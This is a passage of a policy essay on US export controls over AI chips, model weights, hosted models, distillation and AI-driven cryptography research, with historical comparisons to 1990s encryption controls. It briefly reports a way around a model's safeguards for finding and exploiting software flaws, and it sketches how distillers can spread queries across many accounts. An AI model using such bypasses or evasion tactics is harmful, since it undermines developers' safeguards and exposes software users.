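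The economic reasoning is strongest over the long run. Every chip Huawei sells helps pay for its next design and gives programmers a reason to write software for its systems. A Chinese developer that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to put up with worse ones. If it has to rewrite its software for Huawei, it may never return to Nvidia, and Huawei can later offer the finished product in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites *New York Times* reporting that Huawei, which Trump tried to cripple in his first term, is now central to China's AI effort.

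A government also gains leverage when other countries depend on its chips, because it can threaten to withhold only what it normally supplies. But controls can do harm outside China too. A Malaysian company that has to wait for a licence, while an American competitor nearby does not, may start looking for another supplier. Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026), in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*, favour some restrictions but warn that badly designed ones harm American interests and that politicians aren't thinking the consequences through.

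This case is weaker in the short run. If Somala and Bye are right, Huawei's output depends mainly on how many chips SMIC can manufacture. As long as Huawei can sell everything it makes, Nvidia's chips mostly add to China's total supply and displace few of Huawei's. Huawei also has almost no chips left to export to Malaysia or Brazil. According to Rhodium Group, the Chinese government has been trying to do without American chips, so it may protect Huawei's market whatever sales Washington allows.

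Leverage is also a better argument for renting out chips than for selling them, because the United States can end a rental in an afternoon but can't take back an H200 that is already in Shanghai. Amodei's reasoning and the transactional scenario are surprisingly close on this point. A developer keeps any model it trained before losing access, however, which limits that leverage.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia would earn more if it could sell to China, and Anthropic would face weaker competition if Chinese developers had fewer chips. Nvidia's position also changed abruptly during the dispute. Occhino (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* that Huang resigned in November, the government announced its new rule while he was gone, and the board brought him back on 23 November.

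### What could settle the dispute

The last four years are a poor test of strict export controls, because Chinese developers were renting and probably smuggling chips in large numbers for much of that time. Critics can point to Chinese models, which stayed within months of the best American ones, as proof that the controls failed. Supporters can correctly reply that nobody has yet tried the policy they recommend, though that reply would be less convincing after another four years.

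The disagreement is partly about when the important advances will come. Rhodium frames it as a question of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. If this gives the first developer to automate its research a decisive lead, a few extra months around 2027 could matter more than anything in 2035. If the effects arrive gradually, market share and Huawei's long-term growth matter more. A clear and lasting acceleration at the companies with the most compute would support Amodei's view, as would Chinese models falling further behind American ones on private tests in the year after the November rule.

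The other main question is whether controls make China's chip industry grow faster. Growth alone wouldn't show that they do, since Huawei was already expanding and Beijing would have supported it anyway. Somala and Bye's forecast is a useful baseline because they published it in September 2026, before the new rule. If Huawei is still about four years behind in 2028 or 2029, the controls probably haven't sped it up much. If it is only two years behind and leading Chinese developers are training their best models on its chips, Huang's warning will look much more plausible. Large sales of Huawei systems in the five newly restricted countries would also support his warning.

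Whether Amodei's safety argument holds depends on what American companies and their government do with the lead. The controls will have achieved what he hoped for if the gap grows to 12 times and American developers use the extra months for testing and safeguards. But the developers could instead use those months to race one another, which would put the United States further ahead of China without making its developers any more careful.

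## Restricting the spread of AI knowledge and models

A government that starts restricting chips late can still stop future shipments, but it is unlikely to eliminate every copy of information that has already spread widely. Suppose 1,000 people have downloaded a model's weights and, after a new law, each independently has a 99% chance of deleting them. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

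Regulators therefore have to control information before it is published, when they know least about what it can do. This is the main reason to think they have little leverage over knowledge. But developers keep much of what they know to themselves, and governments have tried to control unpublished information before.

### Public cryptography from 1976 to 2000

Cryptography is the study of codes that keep messages secret, and until the 1970s governments did most of the advanced work in it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, had found similar methods a few years earlier, but the agency kept them secret until 1997. This secrecy gave Britain only a short lead, because Diffie and Hellman worked out the idea independently.

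The NSA, GCHQ's American counterpart, worried about public research of this kind. In 1977 one of its employees, writing as a private citizen, warned an engineers' association that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings could break arms export law. Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that they wouldn't bear the legal risk. The next year the government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months, after protests.

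Also in 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised that using the arms rules to license public research would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Such a licence is a prior restraint, meaning an official decides in advance what people may publish. American courts rarely allow this, even for speech that the government could punish afterwards. In the 1980s the NSA had to rely on researchers voluntarily submitting their papers for review.

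The government had more success restricting products. Export rules classed encryption software as a weapon, and companies could generally sell it abroad only with short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker has to try. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit message from Netscape's web browser in eight days, using idle computers at research institutions. The American version of the browser used 128-bit keys, which have 2^88 times as many possible values.

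People abroad could get strong encryption anyway. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case. Meanwhile MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally export, scan and turn back into software.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish his encryption program, sued the government. A federal court in 1996 and an appeals court in 1999 agreed with him that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000, before the rehearing, so the 1999 ruling never became binding precedent.

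The attempt to restrict research failed because the ideas were already public, people in many countries could extend them, and the Constitution protected people who published in the United States. The product controls lasted longer and kept the encryption in much exported software weak for most of the 1990s, until online shopping gave American companies a strong commercial reason to oppose them. They also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers showed that many websites still accepted the short export keys, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

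### Weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security created export classification 4E091 for model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The classification covered closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations and left out published weights, because American export law generally doesn't restrict published information. The Trump administration never enforced the classification and removed it in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes.

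Removing the export classification for model weights probably changed little. Thieves would ignore a licence requirement, and developers that sell access to a model already have a commercial reason to guard its weights. The classification would mainly have limited where developers could choose to put the weights, for example by restricting the use of poorly secured rented data centres abroad.

Keeping weights secret therefore depends mostly on the developers' own precautions. One useful precaution is to limit how much data can leave the data centre, because weights files are so large. Suppose a data centre sends out a million tokens of answers a second, or about 4 megabytes, and blocks any traffic beyond that. A thief who hid a 2-terabyte weights file in 1% of the traffic would get out 40 kilobytes a second and need about 19 months. By then, several newer models would have replaced the stolen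 one. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun to limit outgoing traffic like this. But such a limit doesn't stop an employee from leaving with a copy on a drive, and it does little to protect a training recipe, which might fit in an email.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. A government could instead require a licence before publication, though in the United States this might not survive in court. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

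It isn't clear whether weights count as speech. Developers publish them partly so that other researchers can study them, and the judges in Bernstein's case protected source code for a similar reason. But nobody can read a hundred billion numbers the way people read source code, and most people who download weights just want to run the model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system without waiting for this question to be settled. Such protections usually include narrow criteria for licensing decisions, a short deadline for making them and quick access to a judge.

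The best open-weight models are Chinese, so an American licence would also not cover their publishers, and an American ban would make few capabilities unavailable.

### Access to a hosted model

A developer can withdraw a model it has kept on its own servers. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use them, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

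An American company had reportedly told officials about a way around the models' safeguards that would let users find unknown software flaws and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic considered the problem minor and common to other developers' models. The order applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

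Two weeks later Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5, and on 1 July both models became available again. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it wasn't immediately clear why officials had changed their minds.

The order took effect immediately, although its legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. The order also contradicted the department's old advice that remote use is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in particular countries, but his order covered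 foreigners from every country.

A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the order's breadth unprecedented and criticises its secrecy, because neither the industry nor the public could tell what threat the order addressed. A senior Commerce official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic had complied the day it received the order. A company that needs the government's goodwill for its next release may obey an order that a court would eventually strike down.

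Officials also want to see models before release. An executive order of 2 June called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing the most advanced ones. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have made these reviews compulsory, because the order cited no law authorising it. On 26 June, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI said it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to users the government had vetted. It added that it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

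The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but didn't publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share those models with other governments. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. If so, the United States already has a kind of licensing system, but its criteria aren't public, so developers can't easily tell what would satisfy it.

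### Answers

A closed model's answers are its hardest part to protect, because the developer's business is selling them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to build competing models. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and a developer in Hangzhou that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted the terms. Copyright and trade-secret law probably don't help much either, since American copyright protects only works with a human author and trade-secret law generally allows reverse engineering. The developers' best legal claims are probably for breach of contract, or for fraud by customers who lied about who they were.

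To stop other developers from distilling its model, a seller first has to detect them, which can be difficult. If a developer collects 4 billion tokens, enough to distil much of a model's reasoning, through 10,000 accounts over 100 days, each account needs only 4,000 tokens a day, which many ordinary customers exceed. The seller can check identities, share information about suspicious accounts with other sellers and hide the model's full reasoning, as OpenAI has done since o1. These measures also burden honest customers. Hidden reasoning, for example, makes it harder for them to find out why a model made a mistake.

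The American government can also penalize distillation, for example by cutting off the six Chinese companies named in its September advisory from American chips and cloud services. That would withhold something scarce, but it wouldn't remove the capabilities their models had already gained. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures. Enforcement might still be worthwhile if it makes copying slower and more expensive, since an old model's answers are less useful than a new one's.

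### The dispute over cryptography research

A mathematical discovery is harder to contain than a weights file because people can carry it in their heads. In 2026, American officials tried to contain some such discoveries. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, VandeHei writes, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

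The NSA asked all three companies to pause, according to a Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Anthropic's research had been on hold since October, and Google's had practically stopped in November. The agency is now considering further rules, under which people in the AI industry might need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA might see significant findings first, and companies might have to stop customers from using AI to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest American restriction on cryptography since the 1990s.

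On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or even the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks. But they defended the research, arguing that finding a weakness early gives defenders time to act.

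*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) distinguishes between being careful about disclosure and slowing down discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, wants laboratories to coordinate with security agencies before revealing a flaw, so that people have time to repair their systems. But cryptographers trust a code only after many experts have tried to break it, and a pause by American companies doesn't stop anyone else from trying. Goldwasser discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

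The security expert Christopher Soghoian also expects foreign developers to continue the research: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." OpenAI's Sam Altman, however, said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work proceeds and who sees the results.

The best evidence for Goldwasser's view may be that two companies found weaknesses independently. Anyone with a model of similar ability could presumably do the same, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind. One source says the pause has already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, which is up to two thirds of a 90-day lead.

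In the NSA's favour, a flaw has to stay secret only until people have replaced the vulnerable systems, but a 90-day lead is too short for that. Anthropic and OpenAI are rushing and still expect to need until the first half of 2027, and a small bank or hospital may take years. Secrecy can protect the details in the meantime, while a pause in research mainly leaves defenders less sure which systems to fix first. The strongest reason for a pause is to prevent theft, since nobody can steal an attack that the laboratories haven't discovered.

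### Limits on research itself

Some advocates of slowing AI want an international treaty to restrict research. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence would probably lead to human extinction, published a draft. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, about a sixth of the number used to train Kimi K2.5. Clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. Governments would also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to enforce.

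MIRI wants to limit both compute and research because either limit would fail alone. A compute cap alone would become less effective as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, then after about four years a run at the cap could match one that takes 10^26 operations today. If only research were banned, developers could keep improving their models by using more chips with existing methods.

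Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, explains in a study of past inventions why a cap on clusters would leave much research untouched. The cap would still help enforce the research ban, because nobody could legally test whether a forbidden idea works at scale.

The ban would still be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count chips, but to look for forbidden ideas they would have to interview researchers, depend on whistleblowers and read a great deal of research. The number of AI papers on the main server for unreviewed research rose from about 12,500 in 2021 to nearly 45,000 in 2025, according to the Modern War Institute. A country also couldn't enforce a ban by watching only its own universities. Nearly all of the roughly 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's R1 paper had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

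The closest American precedent for banning research publications is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private citizen works it out. In 1979 a court used the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper published similar information. Nuclear research was easier to keep secret than AI research would be, because many of the experts worked for governments and their ideas were useless without rare materials. AI researchers mostly work for companies and universities, and a few chips may be enough to test a new idea.

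### How long secrecy can last and what it costs

How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many people know it. Suppose that *n* people know a method and that each has a probability *q* of revealing it in any year. If they act independently, the chance that it is still secret after *t* years is

(1 − q)^*nt*

The table uses a *q* of 0.1%, which assumes very loyal employees.

| People who know the secret | Still secret after one year | After three years |
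|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 86% |
| 300 | 74% | 41% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | Practically zero |

The formula leaves out theft and independent discovery. GCHQ's case shows how much independent discovery can matter, since its staff stayed loyal but outsiders found the idea themselves and made it public.

A government can therefore hold back information for a time if only a few companies have it and those companies depend on the government. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google need the government's cooperation for new releases, and officials can reach all three by phone. This was enough to get two models withdrawn for 19 days and some research halted for weeks. The government has no comparable power over the Transformer, which thousands of people understand, or over Chinese model weights that anyone can download. The claim that regulators have little leverage over information is therefore right about published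 knowledge, but too broad when applied to all information.

Using this leverage has drawbacks even when it works. Requiring security clearances would exclude many of the foreign experts American AI companies employ, and some cryptographers fear that the government will classify their work and then forbid them to see it. Restrictions can also hurt defenders. The June order took a powerful tool for finding software flaws away from the people who fix them, and organisations that protect critical infrastructure were among the first to get it back.

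Restrictions may also reduce competition. If the government chooses which "trusted partners" may use a new model first, their competitors have to wait. Keeping methods inside three companies also protects them from smaller American rivals that would have learned from published results. It may do little to slow a Chinese developer that can find the methods for itself. RANE warns that limits on American releases could help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad.

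The Constitution's protection of free expression is strong for research papers, uncertain for weights and probably weaker for the use of a company's servers. But the government can bypass these protections by making informal requests. Bernstein could sue because the government had required him to get a licence. A cryptographer at Anthropic or Google whose employer has agreed to pause her research may have no government order to challenge.
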